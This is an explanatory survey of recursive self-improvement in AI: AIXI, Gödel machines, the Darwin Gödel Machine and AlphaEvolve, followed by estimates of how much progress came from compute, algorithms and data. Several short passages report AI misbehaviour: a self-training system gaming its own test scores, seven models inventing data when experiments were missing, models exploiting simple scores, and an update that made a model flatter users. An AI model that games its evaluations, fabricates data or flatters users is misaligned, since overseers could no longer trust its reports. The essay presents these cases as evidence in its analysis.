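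On large problems, this method takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, if the time limits are easy to calculate. It also works on problems whose answers are slow to check, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. The slowdown now comes from the search for proofs, which adds a fixed delay of more than 40 × 2^(length of the proof in bits + 1) steps. For a 200-bit proof, the length of 25 ordinary characters, the delay is more than 10^36 years on the same computer.

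### AIXI, an agent for every computable world

Universal search needs somebody to pose a problem. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical definition of an agent that acts in an unknown world and tries to collect as much reward as possible. *From AGI to ASI*, of which Hutter is a co-author, describes how it works. AIXI considers every world that a computer program could simulate, including how that world hands out rewards. Before it has seen anything, it gives each world a weight of

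2^(−length of the shortest program that simulates it)

After every observation, it adjusts the weights by the rules of probability. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the worlds that remain.

Suppose AIXI has a button, and a 20-bit program describes a world in which every press earns a reward. A 30-bit program describes a world in which only the first nine presses do. AIXI initially gives the simpler world 1,024 times as much weight, and nine successful presses don't change that ratio. If the tenth press earns nothing, the simpler world's weight falls to zero. AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore, because it tries an unfamiliar action whenever the information is likely to increase its later reward.

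Mathematicians have proved that no agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable worlds with these weights. An agent built for one world can still do better in that world. The proof assumes that the real world is computable and that someone has supplied the rewards and decided how much distant rewards count.

No computer can run AIXI exactly, because no program can reliably find the shortest program for an arbitrary world. The worlds AIXI considers also cannot contain AIXI itself, so it cannot represent itself as an object that might break. A 2025 extension of AIXI addresses the second problem.

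*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* aims for a version that a computer could run and that is at least as intelligent as any other agent with the same time per decision. Hutter settled for an agent that needs a constant multiple of that time. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* explains that this agent considers only programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward. During a long set-up phase, the agent searches for programs that it can prove never overestimate their reward. At every decision, it then runs those programs and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate.

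Each decision takes about 2^l × t steps. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* applies a similar bound to chess, where the agent outplays any brute-force strategy that takes t steps per move if the agent gets 2^l times as long. With l at 100 bits and t at a million steps, one move takes 40 billion years on the computer in the table.

A more promising idea is that large language models already approximate part of AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that training a huge model to predict varied data can be seen as a limited form of AIXI's prediction method, and that developers could add planning. Zenil (2026) tested the comparison in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, using 26 models with up to 35 billion parameters and strings made from three different digits. A predictor that averages over many methods, and gives 10% of the weight to a simple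 method that only counts digits, can never fall more than log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits behind the simple method. The models fell between 4.5 and 128 bits behind it on their worst 24-digit strings, with a median of 36.5.

When Zenil tested six of the models on longer strings, three of them stopped falling behind, so some models may have a weaker form of the guarantee. The models were much smaller than the leading ones, and their training had not prepared them for such strings. The result counts against treating today's models as a form of universal prediction, but it doesn't show what larger ones could do.

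### The Gödel machine

AIXI and universal search never change their own methods. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) defined a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites. The program is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its surroundings and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a list of axioms, which are statements it uses without proof. They describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what the starting program is, what is known about the surroundings, and how to measure success. In one of Schmidhuber's example axioms, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input is "11".

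The proof searcher runs programs that generate proofs, dividing time among them much as universal search does. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would lead to more reward than leaving the code alone. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite at once.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching for rewrites, so it doesn't simply take the first improvement it finds. Suppose it has a billion steps left and earns one unit of reward every 1,000 steps. It could delete its proof searcher and earn a unit every 900 steps, for a total of about 1.1 million units instead of 1 million. But if it continued the search, after 100 million steps it would find a rewrite that earns a unit every 500 steps. Keeping the old code would then earn 1.9 million units, so deleting the searcher is a mistake and no proof in favour of it exists. Schmidhuber calls a rewrite globally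 optimal if the machine can prove that it is better than keeping the old code and continuing to search.

The guarantee holds only if the axioms describe the machine's surroundings correctly. If they don't, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. It must also ignore good rewrites when it cannot prove their benefit, and Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In practice, the lack of proofs is a bigger obstacle than Gödel's theorem. For example, nobody can prove that giving a language model an extra search tool will help it fix software, because the effect depends on billions of weights and on which problems come up.

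### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can rewrite the software around them, which is written in the programming language Python. One round works as follows:

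1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at the start holds a single agent with two simple tools.
2. Another language model reads a record of the parent's failure on a programming task and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks, and on 50 more if it can still edit code. The best agents get up to 200 tasks in all.
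5. Any child that still runs and can edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that scores 50% and already has nine children gets a weight of 0.05, about the same as an agent that scores 20% and has none. The system therefore keeps returning to agents with few children. This helped in the main experiment, where two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their parents.

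After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. A separate run raised the share solved on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit single lines instead of whole files, to make several attempts at a problem, and to have a model choose the best one. The SWE-bench result was comparable to that of the best open-source agent checked by the test's organisers, but below those of the best commercial agents.

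Zhang and colleagues also tried the evolved agents with language models and tests that had played no part in their evolution.

| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with the model o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

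The gains carried over well to other models, but unevenly from one test to another. All the tests were in programming, so they don't show whether the agent became better at anything else.

Better agents also seem to have made better changes. In a version where the original agent made all the changes, progress slowed early, and the full system overtook that version. This is some evidence that the system got better at making improvements, as the grades of self-improvement in the first section require. The frozen language model still limited what any agent could do, and the system could not change its own rules for choosing parents.

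The run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so most of the money probably went to testing. On Polyglot, testing an agent on 60 tasks cost $5. Cheaper compute would allow more rounds, but Zhang and colleagues don't know whether the scores would have kept rising.

### Discovering algorithms and learning rules

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves existing programs. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve gives language models some of the best earlier versions, and the models propose edits. It then runs and scores each new version and keeps a varied selection of good ones in a database for the next round.

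AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64, and the best previous method, which dates from 1969, takes 49. AlphaEvolve also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, which recovered about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

AlphaEvolve also made a key calculation in the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on, 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%. If ten generations of models each brought a further 1% saving, training would take about 10% less time. This is a real feedback loop, but a gain of this size is far too small to cause an intelligence explosion.

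AlphaEvolve's method is fairly general because it can work on any problem for which somebody can write a scoring program. But its discoveries are specific to the problem it was solving, so finding a better way to multiply matrices doesn't help it schedule jobs.

A learning rule can be useful for many tasks. In October 2025, a Google DeepMind team that included David Silver published one that a computer had discovered. Researchers normally write the formula that a reinforcement learning agent uses to adjust its weights, but here a neural network replaced much of that formula. A large group of agents used the network to learn to play video games. The training program then calculated how changes to the network would have affected the agents' scores, and adjusted it so that future agents would learn better.

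In the notation of the first section, the network is part of the update rule U, and the procedure that adjusts it is Γ. After training on 57 Atari games, the discovered rule beat the leading human-designed rules on those games. It also did well on other sets of games not used in its discovery, and a version trained on more varied games did better still. The search used about a thousand cores of Google's TPU chips for less than three days. The learning method therefore improved through experience and carried over to new tasks, but people had designed Γ, and the better rule did not improve it.

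### Successors in 2026

Newer systems let programs change more of the self-improvement process. The Darwin Gödel Machine produces changes using a procedure that people fixed in advance. Hyperagents, a 2026 system by some of the same researchers, can edit that procedure too, and it improved in more than one field, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents differently, judging each agent by all its descendants. By this measure, an agent that scores 30% and has children that reach 50% is a better parent than one that scores 40% and has children that get no further. The same survey describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task, whereas most of the other systems do so between tests.

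A-Evolve-Training went further by changing a model's weights. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that the system ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights without human involvement. Over several weeks and four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and training settings, started the runs, and used the results to choose which changes to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000.

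During the run, new versions began to set record scores on the system's own development test without doing any better on the outside measure. The system needed the outside measure to detect this problem, and it then began to treat unusually high scores on its own test as a warning. People had still set its goal and chosen the range of options it could use.

Chen and colleagues also mention POISE, which discovers new reinforcement learning algorithms for training language models. In principle, such an algorithm could help train the model used to find the next one, though a single discovery cannot show that the gains compound.

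### Every method needs an evaluator

All these systems, including the theoretical ones, need an evaluator, some procedure that scores the results. People supplied it in every case.

| Method | What changes | What judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| Universal search | The candidate program | A program that checks answers |
| AIXI | Beliefs about the world, and so its actions | Rewards |
| Gödel machine | Any part of its own code | Proofs from axioms, including a definition of success |
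| Darwin Gödel Machine | The software around a fixed model | Programming tests |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program | A scoring program |
| Discovered learning rules | The rule that updates an agent's weights | Game scores |
| A-Evolve-Training | A model's weights and how it is trained | Benchmarks and a leaderboard |

This limits generality because few tasks have checks as reliable as those for proofs and software, and better hardware does not change that. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and find that the systems with the strongest evidence of self-improvement use evaluators near the top. They cite an influential study in which language models mostly failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made their answers worse.

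Automated research illustrates the problem with weak evaluators. In one project that Chen and colleagues describe, the best AI agent's papers scored as well as the average human submission to a leading conference when reviewers saw only the text. Reviewers who could also inspect the code and results were less impressed. In another test, seven leading models had to report on experiments with missing data, and all seven made up data. A system trained on the opinions of reviewers who saw only the text would become better at writing convincing papers, but not necessarily at doing research.

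A system might build its own evaluators. Several projects in 2026 trained the evaluator together with the system it evaluates, for example by having a model write new software tests as its programs improve. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether this solves the problem or only shifts it to evaluating the tests. So far, people have usually done that final evaluation.

### Zenil's argument against closed loops

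Zenil tried to prove that a language model cannot keep improving by training on its own output. In his argument, each new model learns from a mixture:

training data = α × fresh data from the world + (1 − α) × the previous model's output

If a model could copy this mixture perfectly, its error would shrink toward zero as long as α stayed above zero. After t rounds, (1 − α)^t of the original error would remain. With 10% fresh data, 22 rounds would remove 90% of the error.

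Problems begin when α reaches zero and each model learns from only a limited sample. Suppose a phrase makes up one in 10,000 of a model's outputs, and the next model learns from 10,000 of them. There is a 37% chance that the sample doesn't contain the phrase. If it doesn't, and the new model copies the frequencies in its sample, the phrase is lost permanently. Over ten rounds, the chance of losing it rises to about 84%. Rare knowledge disappears in this way and the outputs become less varied, which researchers call model collapse.

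Errors also build up. If each round shifts some average in the model's output by about 1 unit in a random direction, the typical error is 10 units after 100 rounds and keeps growing. With 10% fresh data in every round, the error levels off at about 2.3 units because the fresh data moves the average part of the way back each time.

Zenil argues from information theory that a model's output cannot contain more information about the world than the model does, so copying that output cannot add any. He concludes that models that only learn to match their training data cannot improve without outside help, and recommends combining them with programs and equations that a computer can run and test.

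The argument depends on α shrinking to zero. Zenil considers this necessary for a truly autonomous system, but a system could collect fresh data from sensors, experiments or users without human help. The argument also assumes that the new model copies whatever the old one produced. If a test filters out the failures first, the new model learns from different, better examples. When one attempt in 1,000 passes, identifying it provides about ten bits of information that the model did not have. Universal search gains the same amount from a thousandfold increase in compute, and here the model can use that information to start the next search from a better position.

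Zenil accepts that a perfect checker avoids the collapse, as in programs that learn board games by playing against themselves. He argues that no such checker exists for open-ended tasks, that a learned judge would decay along with the model, and that a model will exploit any simple score. These problems are serious, as shown by the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. But they don't prove that self-improvement is impossible, because an imperfect evaluator can still support a good deal of progress. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved using tests that covered only part of programming skill, and its gains carried over to other tests.

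Zenil's experiment illustrates how much a little outside information can do. A program started with the first eight digits of a sequence of zeros and ones and had to work out the rule behind it. In each of 14 rounds, it added one digit to its evidence. The experiment used 48 sequences and three ways of getting the new digits.

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on later digits | Rules found exactly |
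|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true value at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| The true value at the position where the program was least certain | 100% | 100% |

In all three cases, the program's rule fitted all the evidence it had accepted, so the program could not have detected by itself that its predictions were not leading to the correct rule. Choosing which digit to ask for also reduced the average number of rounds needed to find the rule from 7.25 to 5.04. The task was easy in one important respect, because the program could search a list of 11,250 rules that always included the correct one. Real problems have no such list. According to Chen and colleagues, nobody has worked out how much outside information a system needs to keep improving.

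## How much past progress came from compute, algorithms and data

Until recently people did nearly all the work of improving AI software, and their results give some idea of how far better methods can go without better hardware. If hardware is the main limit on generality, most past progress should have come from more compute. Several research groups have tried to estimate how much of the progress came from compute, algorithms and data, and their estimates differ widely.

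### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a developer trains a model with last year's method on 3 × 10^22 FLOP, and it answers 60% of the questions on a test. With a new method, a model reaches 60% after only 10^22 FLOP. The new method needs a third of the compute, so its efficiency gain is 3. If the developer gives the new method the full 3 × 10^22 FLOP, the model should do as well as one trained with the old method on 9 × 10^22. Researchers call this larger figure the effective compute:

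effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Better training data can produce these gains as easily as better algorithms can, so Epoch AI calls them "software progress" and considers the usual name, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer.

The compute used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. If efficiency had tripled every year as well, effective compute would have grown about 13-fold a year. The two factors multiply, so their shares depend on their logarithms:

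share from compute = ln 4.3 / (ln 4.3 + ln 3) ≈ 57%

This measure of efficiency covers what a model can do when its training ends, not whether it can keep learning after deployment. A field could become a thousand times more efficient by this measure while still producing only models with fixed weights.

### The estimate of three times a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and others, gives the standard estimate. It fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every eight months, a gain of almost 3 times a year, or about 22,000 times over the whole period. Training compute grew by a factor of about ten million in the same study, so by these figures it accounted for roughly 60% of the progress.

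The margin of error is very wide, from 1.5 to 64 times a year. The study also assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given date, which Ho now describes as clearly false. If the developers with the best methods also own the most chips, a list of their models can't show which advantage made them better. Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that such biases may have inflated the measured progress about tenfold.

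### Looking for the inventions

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in software efficiency. They ran ablations, replacing one component of a small modern transformer at a time with an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

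Most of the components tested improved training efficiency by less than a factor of 2. The experiments also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language before 2017, which reads text one token at a time. All the changes together made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

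The researchers used published estimates for some other inventions they did not test: factors of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these brings the total to a factor of about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Their explanation is that the largest gains depend on scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes, with between 1.6 million and 29 million weights, and fitted a curve to the avoidable part of the loss:

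LSTM: avoidable loss = 39.7 / C^0.067

transformer: avoidable loss = 86.2 / C^0.093

Increasing training compute tenfold removes 14% of the avoidable loss for an LSTM and 19% for a transformer, so the transformer's lead grows as compute increases. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The researchers estimate that it would have needed 77 times as much at the scale of leading models in 2017.

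The other scale-dependent improvement came from correcting Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size, which had led developers to train models on too little text. The mistake reduces efficiency only slightly at low compute, but the loss grows as compute increases.

Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale of leading models in 2023, the gains are as follows.

| Change | Efficiency gain in 2023 | Share of the total, by logarithm |
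|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

For developers training models with only 10^16 FLOP, algorithmic improvements may have brought a total gain of about 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with an estimated 32-fold gain from ten years of better chips, so small developers may have gained more from hardware than from algorithms.

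Most of the algorithmic gain was available only to developers whose training runs kept growing, which is good evidence that compute was the main limit. But hardware alone was not enough, because without the transformer, developers in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times more compute to reach the same results.

The large factors are extrapolations, however. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers but very little time learning to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

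### Why the total does not divide cleanly

When an algorithm works better at large scale, the share of progress credited to it depends on the order of events. The table illustrates this with the fitted curves, giving the effective compute of four models as a multiple of the first model's. The figures for 10^19 FLOP are well outside the range of the experiments.

| Training compute | LSTM | Transformer |
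|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 1 | 15 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 1,000 | 220,000 |

The share of progress credited to algorithms can depend on the order in which improvements are counted, even when the final model is the same. Suppose a developer starts with the LSTM at 10^16 FLOP and ends with the transformer at 10^19. If the new design comes first, it multiplies effective compute by 15 and the extra hardware then multiplies it by about 15,000, so the design accounts for 22% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the hardware comes first, it contributes a factor of 1,000 and the design contributes 220, which raises the design's share to 44%.

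Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the design used as a baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained on more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always about twice as efficient as those. A field could therefore report rapid algorithmic progress without inventing anything new, as long as it kept increasing compute and comparing its models with an old design.

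This problem is smaller when developers compare recent models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model on 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another on 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so the company reports a gain of 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, it should instead train a model with the 2026 methods on 10^25 FLOP and estimate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at constant compute is 2.5.

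Davidson thinks companies probably measure their gains over short periods, and that scale dependence therefore only slightly weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion. His guess is reasonable, but the companies have not published the figures needed to confirm it.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) allows for the overlap in another way, by treating algorithmic progress as partly a product of investment in compute. In such a model, slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress, so compute's direct share of past progress understates its importance.

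### Faster estimates from newer models

Newer studies cover reasoning models and other improvements made after 2023. Developers now pretrain a model to predict text and then post-train it, partly through reinforcement learning on tasks. Estimates that cover only pretraining therefore miss much of the recent work.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to find a measure of ability that would last, because leading models soon get nearly everything right on any one test. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. Each model has a capability C, each test has a difficulty D, and

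expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the S-shaped function that the spam filter uses to turn its score into a probability, and α sets how quickly results on a test improve with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test should get half the marks.

They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the software. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models in each family shared the same training recipe and differed in compute, which gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

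e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year in total, so software accounted for slightly more than half of the gain. This supports the compute view less strongly than the 2024 study did. The score comes closer to measuring generality because it draws on many tests.

The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. With k from the LLaMA 2 family alone, efficiency improved by a factor of 4 a year, and with k from LLaMA 3.1 it improved by a factor of 20. The full range is a factor of 1 to 50 a year. Ho and colleagues also assumed that software gains are the same at every scale, because they did not have enough data to test this.

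In February 2026, Ho reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI and estimated the gain at around 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The estimate is a judgment, and he tried to include post-training, for which there is little public data. One of his checks suggested a lower gain of 2 to 5 times a year. It compared GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute but did much better on MMLU.

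The highest recent estimates come from tracking the least training compute needed to reach each level of ability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that efficiency improved by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. The result can depend on how inefficiently the first model to reach a level used compute. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. That gap mostly reflects a difference between the two companies in the summer of 2025, and repeating it every month for a year would imply a 244-million-fold improvement in efficiency.

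The next table applies the earlier formula to each estimate, with compute growing 4.3-fold a year throughout. The studies cover different periods and kinds of training, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Share of progress from compute | Range of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | 3 | 57% | 26% to 78% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 66% | 60% to 72% |
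| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 45% | 27% to 100% |
| Epoch AI (2026) | 10 | 39% | 27% to 68% |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 16 to 60 | 26% to 34% | Not calculated |

In the central estimates, compute therefore accounts for between a quarter and two thirds of past progress. The range from Gundlach and colleagues is narrow because it reflects only the uncertainty in one exponent, and most of the software gain they describe also depended on more compute. None of the studies justifies a confident claim that either hardware or software accounted for nearly all of the progress.

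### Better data

An improvement of 10 times a year would compound to a factor of a million in six years. DeepSeek-V3 came out about six years after GPT-2, and Ho doubts that their algorithms differ enough to explain a gain that large. He suspects that better data explains most of it. Developers have moved from lightly filtered web pages to carefully selected text, and they increasingly train on text written by other models.

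Learning from another model can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of a larger model, BERT, while using about 3% of its training compute. This roughly thirtyfold gain in efficiency excludes the compute needed to train BERT first.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested data and algorithms separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published method for building and training a model and a public text dataset. They then trained new models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model. Because loss is hard to compare between models trained on different datasets, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

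Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the six years, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could train an old model on the newer text and still get most of the benefit of the better data. Together, they made training 44 times as efficient, which is a gain of about 1.9 times each year.

The figure of 3.7 is similar to the modest gains that Gundlach and colleagues found in their ablations. It does not include the gain from inventing the transformer, since the oldest model in the comparison, GPT-2, was already a transformer. At this scale, then, recent efficiency gains came mainly from better training text rather than from hardware or new algorithms.

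Patel and Han warn that this may not hold for larger models. A small model can store little, so a developer has to choose its text carefully. A large model has room for mediocre text too and may learn something from it. Strict filtering can make a large model worse, because the developer runs out of text and has to repeat the same pages many times. Evidence from somewhat larger experiments is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other. The researchers who ran the comparison reported a tenfold gain for their own new collection.

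Patel and Han also think that compute efficiency is the wrong measure of what model research achieved. Much of that research made larger training runs possible. As a network grows, the corrections to its weights can become so large or so small that learning breaks down, and the calculation can run out of memory. A fix for a breakdown that occurs only above 10^23 FLOP would show an efficiency gain of 1, meaning no improvement, in a test at 10^19 FLOP. Without that fix, a developer with 10^25 FLOP to spend would get no value from most of it.

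FlashAttention calculates attention using less time and energy but the same number of FLOP, so by definition it adds nothing to algorithmic efficiency as usually measured. Methods like this explain how hardware and ideas can each seem to be the limit. Developers could not have used today's hardware with 2019 software, and most of the software work since then would have been pointless without the newer hardware.

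### The loss curves of 2026

Outside researchers have to guess how much compute the leading companies use and how good their software is. In November 2026, OpenAI released some internal data: *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining results of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that most of the intelligence of modern AI comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly put this intelligence to use.

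*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra and Denain (2026), reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well each model predicted code from OpenAI's own software that had been kept out of its training data. The later rate is 7.1 times the earlier one, so six months of progress in 2026 was worth about three and a half years at the earlier rate.

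Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as evidence that pre-training can still improve. That fits the view that larger training runs will keep producing better models. But a loss curve plotted against time can't show whether the improvement came from compute, algorithms or data, because any of the three would lower the loss.

One explanation attributes much of the steep fall to compute. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused compute all at once. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, is the highest for any model in its database, which is consistent with this account. If gw is right, the fall is partly a one-time recovery and will slow down.

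Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Yet Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important around then. Most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must therefore have come after pretraining. This counts against the simple version of the hardware claim, in which larger pretraining runs drive all progress, although reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also take a lot of compute.

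Data from models with public weights suggests something similar. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares models from different dates that had the same pretraining loss. The newer models were more capable, and capability at fixed loss improved about half as fast (error range 35% to 75%) as it did among the best open models overall. Roughly half of the progress therefore did not show up in the loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the leading companies' models follow the same pattern.

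OpenAI's curve may also not measure ability well. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz worries that the figures may not correct for this. The test also used a small amount of code. In early December, METR noted that two broader measures of capability do not show the break of February 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested this may be because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. That is still a hypothesis, so a sevenfold speed-up in falling loss does not necessarily mean that AI progress sped up by the same factor.

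Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which is less than a ninth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Some of these models were among the most capable in the world at the time. Sam McCandlish, who co-founded Anthropic with Kaplan, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used for Claude and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

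Kaplan and McCandlish are listed first on the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which is among the best evidence for the importance of compute, so their emphasis on algorithms deserves some weight. They also have a commercial interest in presenting Anthropic as efficient, and the company has not published a breakdown that others could check. If they are right, the size of the final training run was not the main limit on Anthropic's recent models. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because a company can train a model on less than 10^26 FLOP after using much more than that on research into how to train it.

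## Whether more research effort can make up for scarce compute

AI companies use far more compute for experiments than for the final training of the models they release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs. The other 90% went into experiments and other training that did not directly affect the weights of a public product. The proportions appear to be similar at Chinese companies.

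The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that research depends on experiments, and experiments need chips. Researchers can rarely tell from theory alone whether a change to a model will help, so they have to test it. A company with a million AI researchers and no extra chips would soon have far more ideas than it could test. Designing its tests more carefully would help only up to a point. Progress would then slow again, because later improvements take more tests to find than earlier ones.

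### Two formulas for research progress

Suppose a project takes six months of human work followed by six months of computing. Four times as much labour cuts the first part to a month and a half, so the project takes 7.5 months instead of 12 and goes 1.6 times as fast. Even with unlimited labour, the computing would still take six months, so adding researchers can at most double the project's speed.

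Economists describe such limits with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let L be labour and K compute, both equal to 1 at the start and equally important. The pace of progress is then

P = [ ½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

In the example, σ is 0.5 and ρ is −1. When σ is below 1, there is a limit to what extra labour can achieve, and that limit rises steeply as σ approaches 1.

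At σ = 1 the ceiling disappears. Kwa (2026), in a note written at METR, uses a formula of this kind from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

P = L^0.55 × K^0.45

The exponents are rough estimates. With compute unchanged, four times the labour gives 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times the progress. The table compares this formula with three cases that have a ceiling.

| Research labour, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | Greenblatt's formula (σ = 1) |
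|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 45 |
| 1 million times | 2.0 | 5.6 | 24 | 2,000 |
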